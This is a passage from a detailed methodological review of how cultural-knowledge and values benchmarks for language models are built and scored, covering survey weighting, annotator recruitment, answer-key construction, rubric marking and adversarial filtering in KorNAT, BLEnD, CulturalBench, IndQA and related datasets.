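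If the traits were unrelated, multiplying all the listed weights would leave an effective sample of about 11 people per question, or just under 30 with an education weight that fits the population figures. The real number is probably higher, because few people with only elementary schooling earn more than 100 million won, so the two largest weights will rarely fall on the same person, but it is still likely to be far below 219. Survey teams often cap their largest weights to make results more stable, though the weighted sample then matches the population slightly less well.

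### Where the 5.5-point margin comes from

Lee and colleagues state that their key is within about 5.5 percentage points of the true Korean answers. The usual worst-case margin at 95% confidence for 219 people is larger:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 219) = 6.6 points

The difference comes mainly from the share they assumed. The margin is widest when half the population chooses an option and narrows as the share moves towards 0 or 1. They set the share at one-fifth, on the grounds that there are five options and they had no prior knowledge of the answers. They also rounded 1.96 up to 2, which gives

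2 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 219) = 5.4 points

Without prior knowledge, the cautious assumption would have been one-half. One-fifth is too low for the answers that matter most, because the survey's most popular option got 42% on average before weighting. At that share, the margin of error is 6.5 points.

Both calculations also assume, wrongly for KorNAT, that the 219 people are a simple random sample and are weighted equally. With an effective sample of 45, the worst-case margin of error would be about 15 points, which still doesn't account for any difference between people who join online surveys and people who don't.

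### Three ways to score a model

KorNAT scores a model's answer to each question by the share of survey respondents who chose the same option. If 35% of respondents chose "agree" and the model also picks "agree", it scores 0.35. The model's Social Value Alignment (SVA) is its average score over all 4,000 questions.

Because respondents disagree, a model can score at most 0.450 with the full weights, by picking the most popular option every time. Without weighting, more than half of the respondents chose the same option on only 698 of the 4,000 questions.

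Part of the disagreement is between people who agree and people who strongly agree. Aggregated SVA (A-SVA) therefore merges the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options, which raises the best possible score to 0.626. Neutral-processed SVA (N-SVA) keeps the five options but makes "neutral" the only correct response when neither side has more than half of the answers. These two invented questions show how the scores differ.

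| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 10% | 20% | 15% | 35% | 20% |
| Question B | 15% | 30% | 15% | 25% | 15% |

On question A, a model that answers "agree" gets 0.35 for SVA, 0.55 for A-SVA and 0.35 for N-SVA. On question B, 45% disagree and 40% agree, so neither side has a majority. A model that picks "disagree", the most popular answer, gets 0.30 for SVA and 0.45 for A-SVA, but 0 for N-SVA. A model that picks "neutral" gets full marks for N-SVA, although only 15% of people chose it. Under N-SVA, "neutral" is the right answer to roughly 29% of KorNAT's 4,000 questions, but it was the respondents' top choice on only 20 of them.

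Lee and colleagues used the full response distribution to avoid the losses of a majority key, and SVA does give a model partial credit for the second most popular answer. But it doesn't reward a model for reproducing the distribution. If a model picks each option with probability q and a share r of people chose that option, its expected score is the sum of q × r over the options. That is an average of the shares, so it can never exceed the largest one. On question A, a model that answers exactly as the population does would score

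0.10² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.235

while a model that always says "agree" scores 0.35. Under the Jensen–Shannon score of Durmus and colleagues, the faithful model would get full marks.

### What happened to the scores

The seven models tested in KorNAT date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are now mainly useful for studying the benchmark. Google's PaLM-2 came first on SVA, scoring 0.330 unweighted and 0.331 fully weighted. Meta's Llama-2 went from 0.253 to 0.252.

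The weights for age and sex hardly matter, because the quotas had already corrected most of the imbalance and men and women gave similar answers. The average Hellinger distance between men's and women's answers was 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random groups of 110 people from the same population would differ by about 0.09 through chance alone.

The other weights did change the key. The best possible SVA was 0.421 without weights, 0.422 with only the age and sex weights, and 0.450 with all of them. The groups given more weight may agree with one another more. The increase may also be noise, because the most popular answer looks more popular than it is when a few people decide the result. With only one respondent, it would always have 100%. A model's average over 4,000 questions can stay the same while the keys to individual questions move up and down, so stable scores are weak evidence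 that each key is reliable.

The choice of score made much more difference. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model from NAVER, was second to last on SVA with 0.253 but came first on N-SVA with 0.414. It was the only model to beat a strategy of always answering "neutral", which scores 0.388. PaLM-2 fell to second to last on N-SVA.

GPT-4's SVA rose from 0.260 to 0.332 when Lee and colleagues changed the prompt to ask how someone from Korea would respond. It also rose to 0.309 when they asked about someone from the USA, so most of the improvement can't have come from knowledge of Korea. GPT-4 had declined to answer about 14% of the questions when the prompt named no country, and it may have declined less often when asked to give an opinion on someone else's behalf.

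To check whether a higher A-SVA score corresponds to a difference people notice, the team compared PaLM-2 and Llama-2, the best and worst models on A-SVA. They showed people both models' opinions on 100 questions, with reasons, and asked which opinion was closer to their own, collecting 107 judgments per question. PaLM-2 won a majority on 94 questions. This is good evidence that A-SVA can separate a strong model from a weak one, but it doesn't show that people would notice a small difference in scores. Some people may also have preferred PaLM-2 because it wrote better than Llama-2, which was trained mostly on English text.

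### Probability, quota and volunteer samples

A probability sample, such as the WVS's in Mexico, justifies using the usual margin-of-error formula, although refusals weaken that justification. A quota sample, such as KorNAT's, matches the population on the chosen traits but includes whoever is available within each group. A volunteer sample has no quotas and includes anyone who responds.

Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) used a volunteer sample in *LKValues* to find the values that most Sri Lankans hold. They ran an online questionnaire in Sinhala, Tamil and English for 30 days and got 205 responses, short of their target of 385. The benchmark includes the 40 values, out of 51 candidates, that more than half of the respondents endorsed.

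They report margins of error of up to about five points at 85% confidence, but at the usual 95%, the worst-case margin for 205 people is 6.8 points. They also corrected for population size, which has almost no effect when 205 people represent 21.8 million. A second survey could therefore easily reverse results near the 50% cut-off, such as "justice", which passed with 52.7%, and "community", which failed with 46.9%. Only three respondents were Burghers, a small Sri Lankan ethnic group, which is too few to estimate the group's values.

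The results also depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and changing the sample would not fix this. Only 7.9% endorsed "anti-corruption" and 10.7% endorsed "democracy", but Muthugala and colleagues warn against reading such figures as a measure of how much people care about these things. In their pilot, many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it more strongly when the question described a situation.

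### Balanced and representative

Researchers often call a quota sample "representative", but the word can mean very different things. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. The participants talked to language models in English and rated the replies, so PRISM records which replies they preferred. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the team ordered samples matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity. These samples were still somewhat skewed, and the team partly corrected them afterwards. For other countries, they balanced the numbers of men and women where they could.

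*PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 participants, describes both its own sample and the original as skewed towards younger, highly educated and White people. About 42% of the original participants were from the United States or the United Kingdom.

Such skews can change which model seems best. Kirk and colleagues simulated groups drawn from their American sample each choosing a favourite model, then measured how much other people liked the choice. Groups of men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed groups. Compared with representative groups of the same size, groups of 100 White people chose models that the whole sample liked more but non-White people liked less.

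Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, were more careful with the word. The team, most of whom work at Meta, built Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between chatbot replies. They wanted the annotators to match each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, ethnicity and education. (For ethnicity they had to use figures for the whole population, because they had none for AI users.)

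The first wave of recruitment left some groups underrepresented. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English in every country, and annotators had to explain their choices in English, which probably kept out people with less schooling. The team recruited a second wave from the underrepresented groups, then used an algorithm to select a sample of 2,215 people whose makeup was within ten percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity.

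The balanced subsets still did not match the population on education. In Brazil, 74% of all annotators had completed a post-secondary degree, as had 73% of the balanced subset. Zhang and colleagues therefore call these subsets "balanced", and note that the subsets match the population on the same traits as PRISM's "representative" samples. They reserve "nationally representative" for a separate survey of 15,000 people that the polling company YouGov ran for them in the same five countries.

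| Sample | People | Traits matched to the target population |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, UK and US subsets | 473 | Age, gender, ethnicity |
| Community Alignment, balanced subsets | 2,215 | Age, gender, ethnicity |
| YouGov survey | 15,000 | Age, gender, education, region, and race in the US |

Even the third sample is representative only in a limited sense. YouGov generally surveys people who have signed up to its online panel, so it is not a probability sample. In India, participants could choose between Hindi and English, which leaves out the many people who read neither.

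The YouGov survey results are also a reason to collect new answers instead of reusing old ones. Respondents chose between chatbot replies that reflected different values, such as religious and secular ones. These dimensions come from the WVS, where they separate countries clearly. In the YouGov survey, people within each country differed a great deal, but the five countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because their prompts were about everyday matters such as travel and writing. An answer key taken from the WVS would have predicted larger differences between countries than people's choices showed.

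### What weighting cannot repair

A weight makes some respondents count for more, on the assumption that they resemble the people the survey missed. Suppose 70% of a country's over-60s use the internet regularly and 60% of those support some policy, but only 20% of the offline over-60s do. True support in the age group is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. An online survey will find about 60%. Giving its older respondents a weight of 1.74 doesn't correct that overestimate and increases its effect on the national result.

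Weighting on more traits helps if those traits explain why respondents' views differ from those of the people the survey missed. If offline people mostly have little schooling, weighting by education will recover some of their views, provided that online people with little schooling think like offline ones. Researchers can't test that assumption with the survey's own data, because offline people didn't answer it. They can, however, compare the weighted results with a good probability sample on a few shared questions. If a new Korean survey repeated ten WVS questions and its results were far from the WVS results, its other answers would be suspect too.

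Some groups have no respondents at all, so weighting can't represent them. Weighting also can't correct for a leading question, a bad translation or respondents who click at random, and it can't keep the answers current. Many of KorNAT's questions concern news from 2022 and 2023, and Lee and colleagues say the dataset will need regular updates.

### Repeating the process for one community

In *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark for Community Values*, Johnson, Reddick and Smith (2025) propose to repeat KorNAT's process in the United States, but argue that a single national standard would fail to represent the country's many cultures. Their planned benchmark, CIVIQ, would start with Black Americans and take its keywords from Black news outlets such as The Root and from long-running disputes over issues such as reparations and school funding. Like KorNAT,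 it would have 4,000 questions on values and 6,000 on common knowledge. The researchers hope for more than 6,000 respondents and intend to use KorNAT's weight formulas.

The plan calls for random sampling within strata, as in the WVS's Mexican survey, but the team would recruit mainly at social events in cities such as Detroit, Washington and Austin. People could take the survey in exchange for admission. This may well reach people who distrust researchers or ignore online surveys, but the sample would consist mostly of people who chose to attend, and it could easily miss Black Americans in rural areas.

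Johnson and colleagues want to balance the sample on a long list of traits. Age, gender, region, type of area and family origin alone make 720 combinations, which leaves an average of about eight people in each if 6,000 take part. The list also includes education, income, faith, disability, sexual orientation and past imprisonment. Weighting by a trait requires a reliable population total, and the US census doesn't ask about religion or sexual orientation, so the team would have to take those totals from other surveys. If they multiply the weights for all these traits as KorNAT did, a few people from the rarest groups could decide many of the answers.

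## Questions written and answered by local residents

International surveys rarely cover what schools serve for lunch or how people keep a seat in a busy café, so researchers who want to test a model on everyday life ask local people to write questions, answer them, or both.

Most of this work follows one of two designs from 2024. For *BLEnD*, Myung and colleagues asked people in 16 places the same 500 questions, in 13 languages. In total, 658 people took part, with five answering each question in each place. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues collected different questions for each place. Local people wrote them with help from a language model, and five other people from the same place checked each one. The benchmark has 1,696 multiple-choice questions in English about 45 countries and regions.

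### Who may take part

People who answered BLEnD's questions had to be native speakers from the place they were asked about and to have lived there for more than half their lives. CulturalBench's question checkers had to hold the country's nationality and to have lived mainly there before age 18. Neither rule requires current residence. A 50-year-old who left China at 18 could check CulturalBench's questions about China, though her knowledge may be 30 years out of date. BLEnD's rule would exclude her. Both rules exclude an immigrant who arrived at 20 and has stayed for 40 years.

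Myung and colleagues had to relax their rule for North Korea because they could find very few annotators. Three of the five had spent less than half their lives in the country, and all five were over 40.

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 problems about practical situations, such as planning a trip or choosing flowers for a festival, in 14 languages and covering 51 regions. For *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026), freelancers in 20 countries filled in the blanks in 100 question templates. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes SuperBLEnD, which extends BLEnD from 16 cultures to 34. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write statements about daily life in five countries and linked them into a knowledge graph (a network of actions and what follows from them). They asked local people whether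 the statements were right.

| Dataset | Who takes part | Whom the rule admits | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturALL | 15 volunteers from universities and industrial labs, native speakers or near-native with over five years' residence and study | Foreigners who have studied the language for years | People outside research |
| Macaron | Two writers per country from the freelancing site Upwork, and three separate checkers, all native speakers with long experience of the place | Emigrants who grew up there, and native speakers who moved there later | Writers who don't freelance online or can't write English, and native speakers of the country's other languages |
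| GaoYao | Full-time employees of language service companies | Professional translators and localisation staff | People in nearly every other occupation |
| Knowledge graph | Two evaluators per country, native speakers with at least a high-school diploma and good English | Educated bilingual people | People who left school early or don't know English |

CulturALL has the loosest rule about where contributors come from. Its 15 volunteers had ten nationalities but covered 51 regions. Chinese nationals wrote the Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese items. The volunteer responsible for Japanese had studied the language for ten years but had lived in Japan for only one, which falls short of the team's own standard.

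The employees in GaoYao are probably better than most people at spotting an ambiguous question or a clumsy translation. But they all do similar work, and a retired farmer would know things about weddings and funerals that they don't.

### Who takes part in practice

Online panels can recruit people who are not typical of a country's population. Myung and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 618 of their annotators, who answered for eight countries. Only one of the 59 annotators for China, two of the 40 for Indonesia and four of the 50 for Iran had lived in that country all their life, compared with about three-quarters of those for Spain, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Many of the Chinese, Indonesian and Iranian annotators were probably still living abroad. More than half of the Chinese and Iranian annotators had a master's degree or a doctorate, and none was over 60.

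In the other eight places, Prolific had too few suitable people, so the team found five annotators for each place itself. These five answered all 500 questions, so one unusual person could influence that place's whole answer key. All five were under 30 in Azerbaijan and West Java, women in Assam, and men in Ethiopia. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that annotators for a country sometimes came from the same locality.

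Such small groups can produce odd answers. When the team asked for the most popular indoor sport in South Korea, two annotators said climbing, while badminton and basketball got one vote each. If one annotator had switched from climbing to badminton, badminton would have come first. Three of the five annotators were under 30, and an older group might well have answered differently. The five young annotators in West Java answered questions about what families do with children at weekends, although some may not have had children.

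The age of CulturalBench's annotators varied widely by region. In North Africa, 69% were under 30 and more than half were students, while in northern Europe only 15% were under 30 and 9% were students. No annotators for West Africa, East Asia, South Asia or Southeast Asia were 60 or older. An item about greetings or dating in Morocco therefore mainly reflects what young people think is normal, while one about northern Europe reflects more input from older people. This age difference could partly explain a gap in a model's scores between the two regions.

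The published profiles for the two datasets don't record whether people lived in a city or the countryside. Annotators on an English-language test such as CulturalBench also have to read English well, which in many countries favours people with more schooling and people in cities.

The choice of writers also affects the topics. Chiu and colleagues let writers choose their own topics, and 14 of the 36 questions about Italy were about food, while ten of the questions about Israel were about religion. To get more variety, the team set a limit of three to seven questions per writer, depending on how many writers it could find. At the highest limit, six people could have written all 36 questions about Italy.

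### How people write the questions

For BLEnD, at least two people from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers then removed duplicates and any question that would make sense in only one place, such as one containing a local name. This left 500 questions that they could ask everywhere, with only the name of the place changed. Using the same questions makes the 16 places directly comparable, but it excludes many customs that have no equivalent elsewhere. CulturalBench, for example, includes a question about how diners in Hong Kong signal that they want more water in their teapot, which would make little sense to ask about Mexico.

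CulturalBench's writers first answered the question "What makes your culture so different from US mainstream culture?" by describing a custom in one or two sentences. A language model turned the description into a question with four options. The writers then tried the question on GPT-3.5 and revised it to make it harder. The software suggested ways to do this, such as adding "not", substituting a synonym, or including a wrong option that would be right in the United States. One example asks when children in Germany typically start drinking alcohol, and offers 14, 16, 18 and 21. The intended answer is 14, and 21 is included to catch a model that relies on American law.

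In a pilot with 27 people, AI drafting saved little time. People took an average of 162 seconds to produce the first version of a question with it and 183 seconds without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Revision had a clearer effect. On questions written without AI suggestions, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 61% on the first versions to 50% by the tenth revision, although the writers had been trying to get wrong answers from a weaker model.

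Asking people to compare their country with the United States affects what they write about. It leads them to describe customs such as taking off one's shoes indoors in Japan, one of the examples in the instructions. But people in South Korea do that too, so a question about it can't show whether a model knows about Japan in particular. Writers are also unlikely to mention a habit their country shares with the United States, however common it is.

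Macaron's templates give writers less freedom. One template lists four gifts and asks how many are suitable for a wedding in a given country. The writer chooses the gifts, writes the correct answer and three wrong ones in English, then translates everything into the local language. The templates make it easier to test the same kind of reasoning in every country, but writers can't use even their best material if it doesn't fit one of the 100 templates.

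A model can write far more items than people can, but many of them would be just as true of other countries. Tonga and colleagues had GPT-4o write statements about Egypt in Arabic and English. Two Egyptian evaluators judged a sample of the Arabic statements and, on average, rated 82.8% as correct but only 13.4% as specific to Egyptian culture. The English statements were rated higher, at 89.2% correct and 56.9% specific.

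### Tourist facts and obscure trivia

When people have to represent their country, they may think first of its famous dishes and festivals. Visitors know about these too, and English web pages describe them at length, so a model can answer questions about them correctly while knowing little about daily life. Chiu and colleagues found a sign of this in their data. A simple program that always picked the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name, without using the question, was right 40.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

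BLEnD's questions about ordinary snacks and street food can reveal when a model relies on famous dishes. In Myung and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 often answered questions about food in West Java with seblak, a well-known local dish. When the team asked about street food, people from West Java mostly said cilok (chewy tapioca balls) or meatballs.

A researcher who wants a difficult test can easily end up asking for facts that most residents don't know. A model that fails such a question may still know the culture as well as a typical resident does.

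Instructions to writers are meant to prevent both problems. BLEnD asks its writers to include as few factual questions as possible and to avoid stereotyped topics, such as who does more of the childcare. In CulturalBench, the software suggests ways to make a question more concrete. Instead of asking what food Japanese people like, for example, a writer could ask what high-school students in Japan commonly have for lunch. Elsetohy and colleagues tell Macaron's writers to prefer everyday knowledge to tourist facts and internet stereotypes, and to leave out trivia that most locals wouldn't know. The wrong options must come from the same culture, so that a model can't find the answer by ruling out the foreign ones.

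Instructions can't do much if the template itself is a poor test of local knowledge. In Macaron's hardest template, the model must say how many of a country's provinces are smaller than a given one. Few residents could do that from memory. In the easiest, the model is given a friend's surname and must say where the friend was probably born, which a foreigner can often guess. Pay may matter too, because people paid by the item have a reason to use the first idea that comes to mind. Macaron's writers got nine dollars for every ten items, including the translations.

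CulturALL deliberately favoured obscure questions. It tried each draft on three models, and if at least two answered correctly, a person tried to make the question harder. One recommended method was to replace a familiar name with a rarer one, such as "Hong Kong" with "MacLehose Trail", a hiking route there. Another was to combine two facts in one question. These methods make a test harder, but some of the added difficulty is in looking things up. Web search raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, from 37.9% to 44.5%.

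Obscure trivia and tourist facts also need different checks. A vote among local people removes obscure trivia, because most voters won't know the answer, but keeps tourist facts, which everyone knows. Trying questions on a model removes many tourist facts but keeps the trivia. CulturalBench uses both checks. CulturALL did not require difficult questions to pass a vote by several local people.

### From a draft to an answer key

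One of BLEnD's questions is "What is a common school cafeteria food in your country?" For South Korea, the team put the country's name in the question and translated it into Korean. The five annotators could each give more than one answer, and four answered kimchi and three answered rice. A model gets the point for either answer in the short-answer test, but only kimchi would be correct in the multiple-choice test.

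One or two annotators in each country removed answers that made no sense and grouped different wordings of the same answer, such as "go to bed" and "sleep". They also translated the answers into English.

When annotators said they didn't know, the team tried to find someone else to answer. Annotators in Northern Nigeria said "I don't know" an average of 1.91 times per question, compared with 0.42 times in South Korea. The instructions warned that the team might reject the work of people who said it too often. This discourages laziness but also gives honest annotators a reason to guess, so the true numbers may be higher.

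A translation error can put wrong answers in the answer key even if everyone answers carefully. BLEnD asks about a popular family activity with a child at the weekend. The Hausa version uses *aikin gida*, which means housework, so three annotators in Northern Nigeria answered "sweep" and one answered "washing". A model that reads the English version and suggests visiting relatives would be marked wrong. Another English question asks for the most important perk that employees get, but the North Korean version names three (social provisions, commendations and holidays at a rest home) and asks which matters most. All of the recorded answers were among those three.

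CulturalBench's main example began as a remark that Singaporeans use packets of tissues to reserve seats. An AI model turned it into the question "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?", with tissues and a book among the four options. Five people then selected every option they thought was right, or said that they didn't know or that the question had no correct answer. An option counted as correct if at least four people selected it. If both tissues and the book met that threshold, the question would ask for every option that applies. Of the 1,696 questions, 142 have more than one correct answer.

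Chiu and colleagues also made a harder version, which presents the four options one at a time for the model to label true or false. The model gets the point only if all four labels are correct, so guessing which option sounds most Singaporean helps less.

In Macaron, three checkers who had not written any of the questions answered all of them in the local language. All three chose the same option on an average of 90.9% of the questions, with 87.0% for South Africa and 94.8% for China. If they had all guessed at random among the four options, they would have agreed about 6% of the time. When the checkers disagreed with the answer key, Elsetohy and colleagues discussed the question with them and the writers, and changed the key if everyone agreed that the checkers were right.

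### What the filters remove

The acceptance rule determines how much disagreement remains in a dataset. People wrote more than 3,600 questions for CulturalBench, and the researchers removed those that weren't about any particular place, which left just over 3,000. They then required four votes out of five to accept a question, which eliminated nearly half of the remaining questions and left 1,696.

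Five voters are too few to make the rule precise. If a share p of a country's people would tick an option, the chance that at least four out of five randomly chosen people tick it is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

When p is 80%, this gives 74%, so about a quarter of customs that common would fail. When p is 50%, it gives 19%, so about one in five options that divide the country evenly would pass. More voters would reduce both kinds of error, but Prolific had fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh, for example.

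The rule also tends to remove customs that belong to one region or minority, which is a serious loss in a country as varied as India. Chiu and colleagues noticed this with questions about Wales, which most people in the rest of the United Kingdom couldn't answer. They reviewed rejected questions about the United Kingdom and the United States and sent some to people from the groups concerned, such as residents of Wales. They couldn't do the same for most other countries, because Prolific doesn't let researchers select people by region or ethnic group there.

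BLEnD's short-answer test keeps far more of the disagreement. The team scores a question even if all five people gave different answers, and leaves it out only if three or more said they didn't know. The multiple-choice version is stricter and drops questions on which no answer got more than one vote, as well as those that at least one person marked as not applicable to the culture.

For SuperBLEnD, Liu and colleagues discarded about 41.1% of the raw answers as invalid or offensive, even though language professionals had supplied them. They also checked that the options didn't overlap. For example, annotators said that people drink beer and carbonated drinks in Malaysian nightclubs, so Pepsi couldn't be used as a wrong option.

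In CulturALL, team members checked one another's items and those GPT-4o had drafted, accepting 75.0%, revising 8.1% and rejecting 16.9%. But the team had two annotators for Chinese and only one for each of the other 13 languages, so a volunteer who wrote in Bengali or Khmer had no second native speaker on the team to check the work. For some items, the researchers searched Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, for posts about other countries and had GPT-4o turn them into drafts, so an item about a foreign country could start from a Chinese tourist's post.

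### How current models score

The most recent results come from the three 2026 benchmark papers. The models tested in them already have successors, so the best current systems may do better.

| Test | Best result reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, 16 cultures | GPT-5-chat | 78.5% |
| SuperBLEnD, the same 16 cultures | GPT-5-chat | 70.4% |
| Macaron | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 86.5% |
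| CulturALL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning and web search | 44.5% |

The first two rows come from Liu and colleagues, who added new wrong options to BLEnD, had a language model rephrase the questions, and tested the effect on only three models. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, fell from 78.1% to 57.3%. Before the changes it had beaten Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, which scored 72.6%. The smaller model is unlikely to have more knowledge of 16 cultures, so its higher score probably came from shortcuts in the wording of the original questions. A score in the high 70s on the multiple-choice version of BLEnD is therefore weak evidence of cultural knowledge.

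On Macaron's multiple-choice questions, the best model scored 89.5% in English and 89.1% in the local languages. Models that anyone can download and run scored 6.8 points lower on average in the local languages than in English. Across all the models, the gap was largest for Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and the Arabic dialects. "How many" questions were the hardest, partly because they require recalling several facts and then counting correctly.

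Lin and colleagues deliberately lowered CulturALL's scores by making easy items harder and removing every item that all 15 of their model set-ups solved. Its much lower scores therefore don't mean that models know less than half of what people in these places know. On the easiest fifth of the remaining items, the best set-up was right 92.6% of the time, compared with 18.5% on the hardest group, which makes up more than half of the test.

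That set-up scored 44.5% when the items were in their original languages and 36.4% when they were in English. The writers had avoided naming the country, so translation removes one of the main clues to where the scene takes place. Models did particularly badly in Japanese. The questions may be harder, but the volunteer listed for Japanese had lived in Japan for only a year, so some of the errors may be in the answer key.

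## Questions and marking criteria written by local experts

Researchers need specialists to test cultural knowledge that most locals lack. Most people from Kolkata could say what guests eat at a wedding there, but few could explain how a particular Bengali novel portrays refugees. Specialists can also give reasons for an answer. A resident of Taipei may know only that a clock makes a bad present, while an expert can add that the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as one for attending a funeral.

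Reasons help when someone has to mark a long answer. BLEnD's lists of accepted answers work when a model replies with a word or two, but not when it writes three paragraphs that are partly right. For those, an expert can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with points, for marking a free-text answer. (Some projects have community members write the criteria.)

### How IndQA marks an answer

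IndQA, a benchmark about India that OpenAI released in November 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 2,278 questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 experts wrote and reviewed the questions. The experts include a chess grandmaster, the editor of a Kannada dictionary, a professor who studies the temples of Odisha and a Telugu actor with more than 750 films. The questions cover ten domains, such as law, food and literature. They are in 12 languages, which are English, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) and ten of India's 22 official languages, but not Urdu or Assamese.

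IndQA covers twelve languages and ten domains, which make 120 combinations with an average of 19 questions and about two experts each. One person's interests can therefore determine much of what IndQA's questions on sport in Odia cover, for example. Other experts reviewed each question, and its author revised it until they approved it. But OpenAI and its partners chose the experts, and nobody polled residents.

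Each question comes with an English translation, an ideal answer and the marking criteria. OwnYourAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the release, reprints a question about the Bengali novel *Dandak Theke Marichjhanpi*. The novel is about refugees whom the Indian government resettled in Dandakaranya, a forested region far from Bengal. The question asks how the novel depicts the lives of lower-caste men and women after the move, and whether the resettlement resulted from government indifference. The Bengali version also asks how the refugees adapted to their changed natural surroundings. The English version asks only about the resettlement's "relation with the new natural landscapes", so a reviewer who relied on the translation could approve a criterion that doesn't fit the original.

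This table uses invented criteria to show how the marking works. One imaginary reply is a fluent history of the resettlement that omits the novel's plot. The other follows the plot closely but leaves out women and the landscape, and includes a character who isn't in the novel.

| Invented criterion | Points | History reply | Plot reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the refugees' lives as the novel shows them | 5 | 0 | 5 |
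| Discusses women's lives separately from men's | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Judges whether the government was indifferent, with evidence from the plot | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Explains how the refugees adapted to the land | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Does not invent characters or scenes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 11 |

The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, so the history reply gets 45% and the plot reply 55%. If every criterion were worth the same, the history reply would score higher, by 60% to 40%. The ranking therefore depends on how much the expert thinks each criterion matters, and another expert on the same novel might choose different points. Criteria about what to avoid can also reward a blank reply, which would get 10% here because it doesn't invent anything. An expert could prevent this by deducting points for an invented scene.

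An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, checks whether a reply meets each criterion. This is easier than judging the overall quality of an essay, but the judge can still make mistakes, particularly in languages it handles less well. OpenAI's announcement does not report how often the judge and the experts agree.

Most Bengalis have probably never read this novel, so a low score on IndQA, like a low score on CulturALL's obscure questions, is weak evidence that a model lacks ordinary local knowledge.

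### What adversarial filtering does to the scores

OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This method, called adversarial filtering, leaves room for future models to improve but makes the scores harder to compare.

Suppose three models each answer half of a large set of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer keeps only the questions that at least two of the three got wrong, which is half of the set. Each of the three models now scores 25%, while a fourth model that is equally good but wasn't used in the filtering still scores 50%. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions, so the fourth model would also score below 50% and the gap would be smaller.

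OpenAI acknowledges that the filter may put all its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models and confuse comparisons with GPT-5. The latest scores found, listed by the Indian exam-preparation company Adda247, date from the launch. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

| Model | Score on IndQA | Used to filter the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 34.9% | Partly |
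| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 34.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 29.7% | No |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | No |
| o3, high reasoning | 28.1% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% | No |

GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is small enough to be due to chance, and it might have been larger without the filter. The table also doesn't show that Grok 4 knows more about India than o3.

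OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track progress within one family of models, but the filter can distort those comparisons too. A new model that is no better than GPT-4o, but makes different mistakes, would score higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI selected the questions partly based on GPT-4o's mistakes. The rise from GPT-4o's 20.3% to GPT-5's 34.9% may therefore overstate the improvement. But OpenAI didn't use GPT-4 Turbo in the filtering, and it still came last, so most of the 23-point difference between it and GPT-5 is probably real.

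Comparisons between languages have a further problem, since each language has its own questions. GPT-5 scored about 45% in Hindi and 44% in Hinglish. The Bengali experts may have written harder questions, though Adda247 took the low scores in Bengali and Telugu as a sign of gaps in what models can do in those scripts. The filter also affects languages unequally. If experts wrote 100 questions in Hindi and 100 in Telugu, all equally hard for people, and the models failed 40 of the Hindi ones and 80 of the Telugu ones, the benchmark would keep only the hardest 40 in Hindi but many moderately easy ones in Telugu. This would make the models' weakness in Telugu look smaller than it is. OpenAI itself warns against using the scores to rank languages.

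Filtering can also raise the share of questions with mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 5% of the draft questions have a faulty rubric and nearly every model fails them, while the models fail 40% of the sound questions. Of every 100 drafts, the filter keeps about five faulty questions and 38 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 12%. The experts' review is the main protection against this.

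### A harmless question and a harmless picture

IndQA questions are openly about Indian culture, so it is clear what kind of knowledge they require. Chatbot users often don't realize that a custom is relevant, so they don't mention it. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt combines a short text and an image that are harmless separately. For example, the text "Should I gift this?" accompanies an image of a clock, which becomes a problem if someone in a Chinese community plans to give the clock to a friend.

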